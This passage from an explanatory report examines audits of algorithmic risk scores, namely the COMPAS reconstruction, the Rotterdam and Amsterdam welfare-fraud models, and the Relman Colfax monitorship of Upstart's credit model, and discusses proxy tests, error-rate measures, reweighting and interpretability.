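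ProPublica used three age brackets (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45) instead of a straight line, but brackets can cause the same problem. On the reconstructed curve, a 26-year-old scores about 0.8 points higher than a 44-year-old with the same record, but the regression treats them as the same age. The median age in the data was 27 for Black defendants and 33 for white defendants. If Black defendants were also younger within the middle bracket, the regression would attribute part of the effect of age to race.

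### What remains after removing age

Rudin and colleagues subtracted the age curve from each defendant's score. They then tried to predict the remainder from criminal history and age at first arrest, using four types of model, each with and without race. For the general score, adding race reduced a linear model's typical error from 0.573 to 0.562 points. The improvements were similarly small, 2% to 3%, for the other models and for the violent score. Rudin and colleagues concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account.

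"At most weakly" still allows a difference large enough to matter. An average difference of 0.2 points between the remainders of two equal-sized groups would produce about the improvement seen in the linear model. On the reconstructed curve, being four years younger has an effect of that size for a defendant under 33. The missing questions about work, education and drug use could account for such a difference. The experiment therefore undermines ProPublica's evidence about the formula but does not prove that the formula contains no proxies for race.

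A more cautious method reports a range for how much the score relies on race and sex. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) considers all the models in a flexible class that predict the violent score well, and finds the ones that rely most and least on race and sex. If the real formula behaves like a member of that class, its reliance lies between those two limits. If the range is wide, a single well-fitting surrogate is not enough to support an auditor's case.

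### The company's reply

Jackson and Mendoza, two of the company's staff, published a response in 2020. Rudin, Wang and Coker quote and answer its main points in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020). Jackson and Mendoza wrote that the researchers had mistaken a "clearly informal description" in the practitioners' guide for a technical one, and that transformations of the variables were beyond the guide's scope. Rudin and colleagues answered, "It is an equation!" They took the response as a sign that they had been right to infer that the company transforms age. The company did not publish the curve, so outsiders cannot check its exact shape.

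Rudin and colleagues improved their reconstruction in response to another of the company's objections. COMPAS counts arrests, but they had counted charges, and one arrest can lead to several charges. When they grouped charges by date to approximate arrests, a clearer relationship between criminal history and the general score began to appear. Their earlier finding that the score hardly depended on criminal history may therefore have resulted partly from counting charges. Outsiders who rebuild a model's inputs from public records can easily make this kind of mistake.

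Jackson and Mendoza also stated that every agency using COMPAS has full access to its variables, logic and scoring process. If so, Broward County could have settled the question about age in minutes by scoring one record at several different ages. The person being scored doesn't have this access. The *Loomis* ruling required presentence reports to include a warning that the company had refused to disclose how it weighed the factors.

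Glenn Rodríguez was denied parole after someone entered wrong information into COMPAS. He found the mistake, but without the formula he couldn't show that it had changed his score. Rudin and colleagues found scores in Broward County that also look wrong, including the lowest possible violence score for a man with 22 arrests and 40 charges. They couldn't tell whether the county had entered his history incorrectly, the public records were wrong, or something in the formula explained the score.

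### Which of ProPublica's findings survive

The unequal error rates are calculated from scores and outcomes, so no discovery about the formula can change them. Rudin and colleagues nevertheless argue that they are poor evidence of unfairness. They tested a rule that predicts rearrest for everyone aged 24 or younger and for nobody else. Its false-alarm rate was about 10 percentage points higher for Black defendants, and the share of rearrested defendants it missed was about 10 points higher for white defendants. COMPAS had larger gaps, but a simple model based on age and prior offences matched them.

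As in the benefits office, a model that ignores group membership can still have unequal error rates across groups, and ignoring membership doesn't make those errors acceptable. A Black defendant who would not have been rearrested bears the same risk of a wrong rating whether the cause is his age or his race, and a court could still ask whether age should count so heavily.

ProPublica's regression does not establish that the COMPAS formula penalises Black defendants beyond the effects of age and criminal history. Rudin and colleagues reproduced its coefficient for race closely, getting 0.52 on slightly different data compared with ProPublica's 0.48, but other models predict the scores almost as well without race.

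### The case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, draws on cases like this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) to argue more broadly that organisations should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. An explanation can't match an opaque model everywhere, since a perfect match would make the original model unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and the reader usually doesn't know which one. Rudin would call regressions like ProPublica's "summaries of predictions", which would at least discourage people from reading them as the model's reasons.

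A judge also needs to know what a score leaves out. The COMPAS score does not depend on how serious the current charge is, so a defendant accused of kidnapping who had no earlier offences received the lowest score. A judge who can read the formula can see that the charge is missing and weigh it separately.

Simple models are also less vulnerable to typing errors. Rudin points out that if clerks mistype 1% of more than 130 answers, most questionnaires will contain a mistake. This overstates the risk to the score. According to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, most of the 137 items assess a person's needs and don't affect the risk score. The violent score uses at most 26 of them. At a 1% error rate, about 23% of defendants would have a mistake among those 26 items, compared with 3% for a rule with three inputs.

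Rudin denies that complex models are generally more accurate on records with meaningful inputs, such as age or number of arrests. Accuracy is the usual argument for complex models. Rudin also reports that a three-rule model predicts rearrest as well as COMPAS does. One such model predicts arrest for men aged 19 or 20, for people aged 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. When Rudin, Wang and Coker ran tests without race as an input, logistic regression was wrong about 33% of the time and the best complex model about 31%. The difference is small, but it might matter to a court handling thousands of cases.

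The evidence that simple models can match complex ones is weaker outside criminal justice, a field in which even the best models predict poorly. In Blattner and colleagues' credit simulation, the simple five-variable model predicted noticeably worse than the complex ones. Rudin could reply that five variables are an arbitrary limit and that a better interpretable model may exist. That is a good reason to make a lender look for one before it deploys an opaque model, but the lender may not find one.

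Kleinberg and Mullainathan argued in 2019 that simplicity can create inequity. A rule that ignores details will treat different people alike, and a disadvantaged group may contain many of the people those details would have helped. In their rejoinder, Rudin and colleagues object that this argument starts from one complex rule and simplifies it. Many models often predict about equally well, so a developer may instead be able to find one that is both simple and fair. Whether such a model exists depends on the data, and the developer has to search for one each time.

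Secrecy also helps companies recover the cost of developing models. Rudin and colleagues accept that companies may need intellectual property protection for this, but they think courts can do without it because academics will build risk scores for free. Lenders can't count on similar help from academics.

The strongest objection is that a readable formula covers only part of the decision system. In *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment*, a reply to Rudin and colleagues, the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova points out that risk scores inform judges' decisions without making them, and that no equation describes how a judge combines a score with everything else. Green's *The False Promise of Risk Assessments* similarly argues that these tools don't make decisions objective, because using them creates many new opportunities for discretion. Partnership on AI, a non-profit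 coalition, warns that judges may also misread the labels "low", "medium" and "high", assuming that the categories are similar in size or that they describe absolute levels of risk, when they only rank people against each other. A court or welfare office that adopts an interpretable model, as Amsterdam did in a pilot to detect welfare fraud, still has to compare what its staff decide with what happens to the people affected.

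## Welfare fraud models in Rotterdam and Amsterdam

Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom that works with partner media, led audits of welfare-fraud models in Rotterdam, published in 2023, and Amsterdam, published in 2025. The journalists who audited COMPAS had scores and outcomes but could not run the model. The Rotterdam auditors could run the model as often as they liked but had no outcomes, and the Amsterdam auditors had both a model and totals of its outcomes. Rotterdam's model was too complex for anyone to read, while Amsterdam deliberately chose an interpretable one. Comparing the two cases gives some evidence of how much a readable model helps an auditor, although the cities differed in many other ways.

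### How journalists got Rotterdam's model

About 30,000 people in Rotterdam receive welfare. From 2017 to 2021 the city used a model, first built by the consulting firm Accenture, to rank them by the risk that they were breaking the rules, deliberately or by mistake. The model had 315 inputs, from age and gender to the length of a person's last relationship. It ran these through 500 decision trees of up to nine questions each. Later trees corrected errors left by earlier ones, and together they produced a score between 0 and 1. The city referred people in the top tenth for investigation, and typically investigated 1,000 to 1,500 people a year.

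In some investigations officials checked bank statements, and in others they visited people's homes and reportedly counted toothbrushes. But in Gemeente Rotterdam's *Privacywaakhond tikt Rotterdam op de vingers* (2023), the city's executive told the council that the model selected people only for a periodic interview, which mostly corrects mistakes, and never for a fraud investigation. Lighthouse found, however, that small errors had led to benefit cuts and large repayment demands.

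Lighthouse sent more than 100 information requests to public bodies across Europe. Rotterdam released its source code, list of inputs, performance evaluations and handbook for data scientists. It withheld the file containing the trained trees, which is needed to calculate a score, saying that cheats could use it to game the system. According to the Pulitzer Center's *How We Did It* (2023), Lighthouse replied that people can't change most of the characteristics the model uses, such as age. That argument is weaker for inputs people can change, such as how often they email the city.

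During a year of negotiations, the city offered artificial data for training a similar model, then a session on an offline computer in its basement, but it withdrew both offers. An independent committee heard Lighthouse's appeal in September 2022, and days later the city agreed to hand over the model file.

The city still refused to release the training data, citing privacy, but sent charts showing the distribution of each input. The code behind the charts turned out to contain the training records of 12,707 people the city had previously investigated, without names or postcodes. The city confirmed it had disclosed the records by accident and asked Lighthouse to delete them. After consulting privacy experts and lawyers, Lighthouse kept them for the analysis under restricted access and promised to delete them after publication.

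Few auditors can count on such luck. In *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, Feathers describes a US non-profit that obtained contracts promising validation tests of a fraud model. When the non-profit asked for the results, agencies resisted or said they were confidential.

### The set-everyone-to-one-value test

To find out how gender affected the score, Lighthouse took these steps:

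1. It made two copies of the 12,707 records.
2. It set everyone's gender to "man" in one copy and "woman" in the other, leaving everything else alone.
3. It ran the model on both copies, so that each person had two scores.
4. It compared the two sets of scores, and counted how many people in each copy scored above the threshold for the top tenth.

The average difference between the two sets of scores is the difference between two points on a partial-dependence curve.

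The test works because the model always gives the same score to the same record. Each person's two records differ only in gender, so gender must account for the whole difference between their scores. Lighthouse therefore did not need the statistical adjustment that ProPublica made when it compared different defendants, where the result depended on getting the adjustment right.

Having the model file made the test practical. Testing two values for each of 315 inputs on every record takes about eight million scores.

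Some inputs can't sensibly be changed alone. For example, a person with two children must also be recorded as a parent. Lighthouse found more than 130 such rules in the city's code and data, and changed linked inputs together. Some of the altered records were still unlikely, such as those of people over 60 with a young child.

Lighthouse also compared real groups, such as the men and women in the original records. The table shows results from both comparisons. The threshold is the score that 10% of the original records exceed.

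| Characteristic | Comparing real groups | Changing the input for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | Women score 0.01 higher on average | Scores are almost 0.02 higher as women; 11.3% exceed the threshold as women, 9.0% as men |
| Parenthood | About 17% of parents exceed the threshold | 10.9% exceed it when everyone has one child |
| Dutch language requirement | People who have not passed are almost twice as likely to exceed the threshold | Over 1.5 times as likely as when everyone passed 720 days ago |
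| All measures of Dutch proficiency | | 2.22 times as likely with poor Dutch as with good Dutch |
| Age | Younger people score higher | The average score ranges from 0.45 to 0.559 |
| Financial problems | About 17% of people with problems exceed the threshold | |

The two columns differ because real groups also differ in other characteristics. The effect of changing only gender was about twice the difference found by comparing real women and men, so women's other characteristics must have partly offset it. For parenthood, comparing real groups gave the larger figure. Most of that difference came from other inputs that tend to go with being a parent, such as having been in a relationship. An auditor who compared only real groups would have understated the model's use of gender and overstated its use of parenthood.

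Averages could hide opposite effects on different people. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), first published by WIRED, explains that a decision tree can apply different criteria to men and women. Being male may therefore raise one person's score and lower another's.

The story concludes that the model discriminated by ethnicity and gender. The evidence for gender is direct, because gender was an input and changing it changed the score. It is less direct for ethnicity, which was not in the records, so Lighthouse could not calculate flag rates for ethnic groups and used about 20 language inputs as a proxy. The proxy is imperfect, but the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has said that selecting people as high-risk by language is indirect discrimination by origin. The city later accepted that the language inputs were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background.

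### Profiles of invented people

No one can test every combination of 315 inputs, so Lighthouse built profiles from interviews with people the city had investigated and from inputs it already knew to raise scores. When it gave everyone in the data the characteristics of a migrant mother, more than 26% exceeded the threshold, over five times as many as when it gave everyone the characteristics of a single Dutch man. These figures show how much the inputs can raise scores in combination, but they exaggerate typical differences between groups because Lighthouse chose characteristics that produce high scores.

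WIRED's story gave a local explanation by changing one profile, one characteristic at a time. The starting profile was a typical man of 30 born in Rotterdam, who ranked 16,815th of 30,000, with higher numbers closer to an investigation. Changing the man to a woman moved the profile up 4,542 places. Having two children added 2,134 places, the recent end of a long relationship added 3,267, and trouble paying bills added 1,959. The resulting profile, "Sara", would rank 28,717th, well inside the top tenth.

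The total is more informative than the individual steps. As with Shapley values, the credit each characteristic receives can depend on the order of the changes, and the story shows only one order. The ranks are also approximate because Lighthouse did not have the city's real list. It instead generated 30,000 scores from a bell curve with the average and spread the city had reported, and placed Sara among them.

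### What the model file could not show

Lighthouse asked for the results of past investigations, but the city refused. Lighthouse could therefore measure how much more often the model flagged women than men, but it could not compare error rates or determine whether investigators found violations more often among the women they checked than among the men. Without this evidence, an explanation of the benefits office's model cannot establish whether its flags are justified.

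Even complete results would have needed careful interpretation, because the city chose only some of the people it investigated at random. It chose others because of anonymous tips or themed checks, such as a check of all men in one area. If tips are more accurate than themed checks and more of them concern women, the records will show more violations among women even if men break the rules equally often. A model trained on those records will learn to give women higher risk scores.

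The training data were also unrepresentative. About half the people in them had broken a rule, compared with around 21% of people the city picked at random. Scores in the training data therefore tended to be higher than among welfare recipients generally, which also raised the threshold that Lighthouse calculated from them. Lighthouse repeated its tests on artificial records and mostly got similar results. But it generated those records to resemble the training data, so they can't make up for people missing from those data.

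The training data included only 52 people under 27, whereas a representative sample would have included about 880. Age was nevertheless the model's most important input, nearly three times as important as the next. An accurate explanation of the model would show that being young raises the score, but only someone who looked at the training data would learn how little evidence supported this.

The files also revealed flaws that a ranking of inputs would not show. The model coded caseworkers' general comments as 1 if there was a comment and 0 if there was none, so "shows no desire to achieve results" had the same effect as "shows desire to achieve results". The caseworkers' manual did not mention that the model used their notes. About half of the people in the data had the code 0 for the language they spoke, and the city did not know what the code meant.

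Lighthouse also reports the city's finding that the model was only 50% more accurate than random selection. If accuracy here means the share of investigations that find a violation, and random checks find 21 in 100, the model would find about 32. Those 11 extra violations per 100 checks would make it better than chance, although Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the city's performance chart, called it "essentially random guessing". The city would still have to justify how unequally it distributed the checks.

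### What official auditors had already found

*Gekleurde technologie*, a 2021 report by Rotterdam's court of audit (Rekenkamer Rotterdam), criticised the model two years before the journalists did. It found that nobody could trace which choices the city had made on ethical questions, and that people called for re-examination could not find out what part the model had played. It warned that low literacy could act as a proxy and produce biased results, and that the city had not done enough to prevent this. The city accepted all six recommendations.

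In a written answer to parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2021), ministers relayed the city's defence that the model estimated the risk of fraud rather than detecting it. An estimate of risk can also be biased, so this defence doesn't answer the warning.

Rotterdam last used the model in 2021, although some later accounts credit the 2023 investigation with ending the system. The city told Lighthouse that it stopped because its own tests had found bias that it couldn't remove after changing the inputs four times. By September 2023 it had also paused work on a successor. The court of audit later examined the city's algorithms again and, according to Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI*, was considerably less critical than before.

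*Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023) gives the advice of a committee convened by the Dutch non-profit Algorithm Audit on which inputs a city may use. The committee rejected gender, postcode, low literacy, number of children and caseworkers' impressions of assertiveness, but accepted age and missed appointments. It also judged Rotterdam's type of model too complex to explain to citizens. The city could tell someone only how many decision trees had selected them for, say, their age or their living arrangements, which gives them little to contest. The committee recommended simpler models and continuous random checks to monitor for bias.

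A model can use an input badly even if the input is acceptable in principle. The committee's approval of age would also have allowed age in Rotterdam's model, which had only 52 young people to learn from.

van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025), in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, argue that the city could have identified the biases before using the model, by examining its categories against the history of Dutch welfare. They have a point, since the court of audit did identify a suspicious proxy without publishing any test of its effect. But a list of inputs doesn't show the direction or size of their effects. Someone reading Rotterdam's list could not have known that parenthood in itself raised scores only slightly. The method is also less useful when a city has already removed the suspicious inputs, as Amsterdam had.

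### Amsterdam's interpretable model

Amsterdam's model, Smart Check, screened new welfare applications and sent suspicious ones to investigators. Caseworkers had previously decided which applications to send. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), first published by MIT Technology Review, reports that the city hoped to investigate fewer applicants while finding errors in a larger share of them. The city consulted outside experts, the consulting firm Deloitte, and a council of welfare recipients and advocates. The council persuaded the city to drop some inputs, including age, but still opposed the project.

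Smart Check is an explainable boosting machine, which in its basic form adds up one readable curve per input and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. The model flagged applicants who scored above 0.56. Its 15 inputs included previous benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. They did not include gender, nationality or any other protected characteristic, and the city tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes.

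Because the model has no nationality input to change, an auditor has to compare real groups, using nationality data from other records. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results for the first version of the city's model.

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 17.68% | 13.70% |
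| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not warrant investigation | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 33.33% | 39.60% |

The model was harder on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures, but harder on Dutch applicants by the last. The city chose to equalise the second because it believed groups should share the burden of needless investigations equally. This measure is also practical, because calculating it requires investigating only the people the model flags. But it made the gap look smaller. By this measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged. Among applicants who had done nothing to warrant investigation, non-Dutch applicants were 70% more likely to be flagged.

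The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch ones warranted investigation. Caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people, so suspicious cases were probably over-represented in these data. "Warranted investigation" is also an official's judgement, and the city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation. If officials judged non-Dutch applicants more harshly, some wrong flags would count as correct, and the table would understate the bias.

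### Reweighting and the pilot

The city tried to correct the bias by reweighting its training data, which came from about 3,400 past investigations. Suppose such data contain 100 people with Western nationalities, of whom 40 warranted investigation, and 100 with non-Western nationalities, of whom 60 did. The developer counts each of the 40 as 1.25 people and each of the 60 as 0.83, so that both groups contribute 50. Among people who did not warrant investigation, the developer counts each Western person as 0.83 and each non-Western person as 1.25. In the reweighted data, nationality no longer predicts whether someone warranted investigation, and neither does any input that predicted this only because it correlated with nationality.

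Before reweighting, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with non-Western nationalities as those with Western ones, and afterwards the rates were almost equal. But the city had corrected only for nationality, and Lighthouse found that a gap between full-time parents and other applicants had widened. The gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong also grew. As with COMPAS, an imperfect model generally can't equalise every measure, but a more accurate one could narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse slightly overstates the problem when it writes that such trade-offs are mathematically guaranteed.

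In mid-2023 the city tried the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications. Bias reappeared, in the opposite direction from the first version. The reweighted model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also increased the number of investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted one. The city ended the pilot in November 2023.

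According to Lighthouse, the model flagged too many people because more than half of the training cases had warranted investigation, and a threshold that suited those cases was too low for ordinary applicants. The city could have fixed this by raising the threshold. It is less clear why the bias changed direction, and chance may have contributed. Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and that the model wrongly flagged 16.5% of the women and 13.5% of the men. Women would then be 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged, but the gap of 3 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 3.5 points.

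Another possible explanation lies with the applicants or the officials who judged them. In an earlier comparison, the city had found that its caseworkers were also more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, as the model did in the pilot. Applications from these groups may more often look suspicious without good reason, or investigators may clear these applicants more readily, but it is impossible to tell which from totals alone.

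### Why the curves did not reveal the bias

The reweighted model treated nationalities about equally in the earlier data but unequally in the pilot, because the city applied it to different people. Its curves were the same both times, so nobody could have found the difference by studying them.

As in the benefits office, flag rates also depend on how many people in each group have the characteristics that raise the score. Error rates depend on how many of those people made an error in their application. A curve shows neither number, and both can change between a test and live use.

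The readable curves in Amsterdam's model can show a caseworker why it flagged an application, and an auditor can compare the curves before and after reweighting to see which inputs lost influence. Rotterdam's 500 trees offer no comparably simple view. But outcomes from Amsterdam's live pilot contradicted the city's earlier tests, which had suggested that the model was both fair and 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

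### Letting the city run the auditors' tests

Amsterdam gave Lighthouse Reports several versions of the model, the code and extensive documentation after a public records request. European data protection law barred the city from sharing records of real applicants and their outcomes, so Lighthouse designed tests that the city ran on the real data, returning only totals. Lighthouse's *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this arrangement as the first of its kind that Lighthouse knows of.

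The city divided applicants in eight ways, including by gender, age, citizenship and parenthood, and reported how many in each group were rightly flagged, wrongly flagged, rightly left alone and wrongly left alone. The tests covered three datasets, and the model before and after reweighting. Sharing only counts protects applicants because the auditor never receives an individual's record, although a count of one or two people could still reveal something about them.

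Asking for counts let the auditors calculate every measure in the table above, including those the city had not tried to equalise. This is how they found that parents were more likely to be wrongly flagged. The city later said that its own bias analysis had not covered whether applicants had children.

Separate counts for women and for non-Dutch applicants do not show how the model treated non-Dutch women. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that reweighting by nationality could leave a bias against women with a migration background, or against migrant women in certain postcodes. To check for such biases, the auditors would have had to ask the city for more tests, and the groups would soon have become too small to give reliable rates or protect privacy.

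Lighthouse also had to trust the city to report the numbers correctly. It acknowledges that they could have been wrong or fabricated, but it saw no sign of this, and the numbers largely matched unpublished internal reports. The auditors could also check the numbers against each other, because all eight ways of dividing applicants should describe the same people. In each dataset, the total number of men and women wrongly flagged should equal the total number of Dutch and non-Dutch applicants wrongly flagged, apart from anyone with missing information. This check catches careless errors, but a determined operator could make false totals agree.

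The results themselves are also somewhat reassuring, because a city that wanted to deceive auditors would hardly have invented a strong bias in its own model. This reasoning supports the unfavourable results for the first version and the pilot more than the favourable ones after reweighting.

The city could not fully reproduce its own work. It could not recreate the original split of its data into training and test cases, and its new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its published bias report by more than rounding could explain, although they led to the same conclusions. Other operators could avoid the first problem by saving a list of the cases in each set. The second is harder to diagnose from outside, because an auditor who sees only totals can't tell whether the data, the model or the code has changed.

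Lighthouse thinks that the arrangement could become a template for auditing public bodies, though it was slow and required cooperation throughout.

### Responses and other European systems

Amsterdam has given up on using AI to assess welfare applicants. Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser who worked on the project, said in March 2025, "We're not going to do that anymore." The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

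People involved disagree about what the failure means. De Zwart thinks no amount of testing could have justified using past behaviour to predict what citizens will do. The project's manager wanted another year to improve the model. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on it, objects that the city has returned to caseworkers whose decisions its own analysis found to be biased. The Pulitzer Center reports that the city promised to study human bias in the welfare process but repeatedly postponed the work. Without that study, nobody can say whether ending the pilot made the welfare process fairer.

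The public record is also out of date. Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry for Smart Check in the Dutch government's list of algorithms, marks the model as out of use. But the entry, last changed in September 2025, still states that the model treats most groups more equally than the existing process and identifies suspicious applications better than staff. These claims reflect what the city expected before the pilot, so an auditor who relied on the entry would not learn the pilot's results.

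Other audits in Europe have mostly had less information to work with. France's family benefits agency, CNAF, confirmed to Lighthouse that it had never audited its model for bias. Campaigners are taking the agency to court, alleging that the model discriminates against people with low incomes or disabilities. Rekenkamer Utrecht's *Publiekssamenvatting rekenkamerrapport 'Verantwoord omgaan met algoritmes'* (2025) found that city staff in Utrecht did not always properly follow the city's rules for using algorithms, so it was sometimes unclear whether they had done enough to reduce the risks. The audit covered procedures and did not test how a welfare model treats different groups.

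In Denmark, staff decisions greatly change the effect of the models. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023), Copenhagen investigates only 13% of the cases that the national benefits agency's data unit flags. An auditor who studied only the flags would not know which people the city investigated, and staff could widen or narrow any gap between groups when they choose which cases to pursue.

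## Upstart's lending model, audited by agreement

Amsterdam ran the journalists' tests itself and did not give them its records. Upstart, a US company that scores loan applicants for partner banks, gave its auditors more access. From December 2020 to March 2024, the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax tested Upstart's credit model on real applicants' data and published its methods and main findings. This is the best documented audit of a commercial credit model done with the operator's cooperation.

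Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021), the first of four reports under that title, describes the black-box test that began the dispute behind the audit. Upstart's model uses information about education. In February 2020 an advocacy group, the Student Borrower Protection Center, published quotes from Upstart's website for a 24-year-old New Yorker who wanted to borrow $30,000, changing only the university. A graduate of Howard, a historically Black university, would have paid $3,499 more over the life of the loan than a graduate of New York University. Upstart replied that changes to its model and to the person's credit report during the two and a half months of testing explained about half of the differences. The Center disputed this but could not rerun the old model to check.

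Upstart had been sorting about 2,700 schools into eight groups, mainly by students' entrance test scores, and more than 95% of historically Black colleges were in the bottom half. It then switched to graduates' incomes, which it adjusted so that schools where at least 80% of students belong to one minority group would match other schools on average. If graduates of such a school earn 10% more than the average for these minority schools, the model treats the school as 10% above the average for all schools. The audit covered only the changed model, so it can't show how much the changes helped.

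### Who appointed the monitor, and on what terms

The NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *Auditing Agreement* (2020) sets out the terms of the audit. The Fund, a civil rights organisation, signed it with the Student Borrower Protection Center and Upstart. The three parties chose Relman Colfax as a neutral monitor. Upstart paid, up to a limit of $1.75 million, but the fee did not depend on the findings and Upstart could not dismiss the monitor without good cause. Relman Colfax brought in Sentrana, a machine-learning firm, and Bernard Siskin, a statistician who specialises in measuring discrimination.

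Upstart promised to adopt the monitor's recommendations. In return, the two groups promised not to sue it during the agreement under the Fair Housing Act or the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), the main US law against discrimination in lending. If Upstart refused a recommendation, the groups could end the agreement and sue under those laws, but they could not ask a court to enforce the recommendation. All parties could comment on drafts, and the monitor decided the final text, but its public reports could not include Upstart's specific results on any test.

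The monitor, Relman Colfax, received data on individual applicants, a list of the model's inputs, and software that turned scores into prices. Upstart did not have to hand over source code or other details of the algorithm unless the monitor considered them reasonably necessary. Much of the work used a facsimile of the model, and promising results were then confirmed on Upstart's own system. The inputs had generic names in the main proxy tests. In its final report (March 2024), Relman Colfax complained that such safeguards made testing much slower than a company's internal tests or a regulator's confidential ones.

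US lenders usually don't know an applicant's race unless the loan is a mortgage, so Upstart estimated it from surnames and addresses. An applicant with an estimated 50% chance of being Black and a 50% chance of being white counted as half an applicant in each group. Errors in these estimates affect every result about race.

### Testing the inputs as proxies

Under US law, a lender that uses race or a close proxy for race in a credit model commits disparate treatment, or direct discrimination, even if it means no harm. Courts and regulators have not precisely defined a close proxy. The second report (November 2021) uses a common definition: an input that helps predict repayment solely or largely because it is correlated with a protected characteristic. The monitor therefore had to ask whether Upstart's inputs predicted race and, if so, whether they would still predict repayment among people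 of the same race.

For the first question, Relman Colfax built models that used the same inputs as Upstart's model but predicted each borrower's race instead of repayment. It called this "surrogate modelling", although the models did not imitate Upstart's. One was a regression based on a weighted sum of all the inputs, and another was a random forest, a collection of decision trees. The monitor compared both with a "null model" that assigned race at random in proportion to the size of each group.

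It scored the guesses with a measure called F1:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Here $P$ is the share of people assigned to a group who belong to it, and $R$ is the share of the group's members whom the model assigns to it. A perfect score is 1. The table includes the tests for sex and age, which the monitor ran later and published in its third report (September 2022).

| What the model tried to predict | Random guessing | Weighted sum of inputs | Random forest |
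|---|---|---|---|
| Race and national origin | 0.434 | 0.495 | 0.480 |
| Sex | 0.649 | 0.748 | 0.694 |
| Whether the borrower is 62 or older | 0.062 | 0.557 | 0.538 |

The monitor concluded that the inputs did not predict race or sex much better than guessing, but did predict age. It did not say how large an improvement would have been a concern, and some auditors might have investigated the rise from 0.649 to 0.748 for sex.

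Next, the monitor used a measure called Information Value to rate how well each input separated the groups. It planned to investigate any input that scored above 0.3. Every input scored below 0.1 for race, and none exceeded 0.3 for sex. Several exceeded 0.3 for age, which is unsurprising because people who have held credit accounts for decades tend to be older.

Many of the inputs were nearly identical, so rating them one at a time could be misleading. The monitor therefore condensed them into uncorrelated combinations and discarded just over half of these as unimportant. It then had to remove about 200 more before a model's predictions of race were no better than the null model's. Relman Colfax took this as evidence that even the strongest combinations were weak predictors of race. But it also suggests that many parts of the data contain a little information about race, which a complex model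 might combine.

The second question arose only for age, because no input had failed the tests for race or sex. An input that is useful only for separating two groups should be useless in a model trained on one of them, so the monitor, Relman Colfax, trained one version of Upstart's model on borrowers under 62 and another on borrowers aged 62 or older, each with and without the suspicious inputs. Removing the inputs had a small effect on accuracy, but the effect was statistically significant in at least one version. The monitor concluded that the inputs were probably not acting as proxies for being 62 or older.

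This test is weaker than it looks. A small remaining effect shows that an input's value does not come *solely* from separating the two groups, but the definition also covers inputs whose value comes *largely* from doing so. The younger group also includes both 25-year-olds and 60-year-olds, so a graduation year could improve predictions within that group just by revealing age.

As a further check, Upstart used SHAP to calculate how much one confidential set of inputs contributed to the scores of older and younger applicants. The average and median contributions were nearly identical for the two groups. The monitor treated this as confirmation, but Upstart did the calculation itself, and it could have missed opposite effects that cancelled out.

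Upstart already limited how much some inputs could reveal about age. For example, a lender can treat every credit account older than ten years as ten years old. The monitor recommended a stricter limit for less traditional inputs such as graduation year, and Upstart adopted it.

### Proxies formed inside the model

Two inputs that reveal nothing about a person's group separately can identify it exactly in combination. Suppose that a lender has 400 applicants and two yes-or-no inputs:

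| | Neither is true | Only the first is true | Only the second is true | Both are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Group B | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Each of the two inputs is true for half of group A and half of group B. An auditor who tests them one at a time will find no connection with group membership, and no weighted sum of the two can separate the groups. But a decision tree that uses both can identify everyone's group, because members of A have exactly one true input and members of B have both or neither.

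A complex credit model can form such combinations during training even if nobody intended it. Upstart said its model had more than 1,500 inputs, which makes over a million possible pairs, and combinations can be larger than pairs. The monitor's random forest could also combine inputs, so its low score for race is somewhat reassuring. But a random forest usually chooses each question by how well it separates the groups on its own, so it could easily overlook the pair in the table. Upstart's model, which was trained to predict repayment, might use both inputs for that purpose.

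Relman Colfax acknowledged this limit: "we cannot conclusively eliminate the possibility that proxies exist." It suggested that Upstart keep weighing this risk, and the feasibility of more interpretable model structures, against the benefits of its complex model. A model that only adds up one curve per input, for example, doesn't form combinations of inputs that might act as proxies. But the monitor noted that a flexible model might make it easier to reduce disparities. Upstart said that it already weighed these risks and benefits. An auditor with the full model could try to extract the combinations of inputs that the model relies on most and test whether they predict race.

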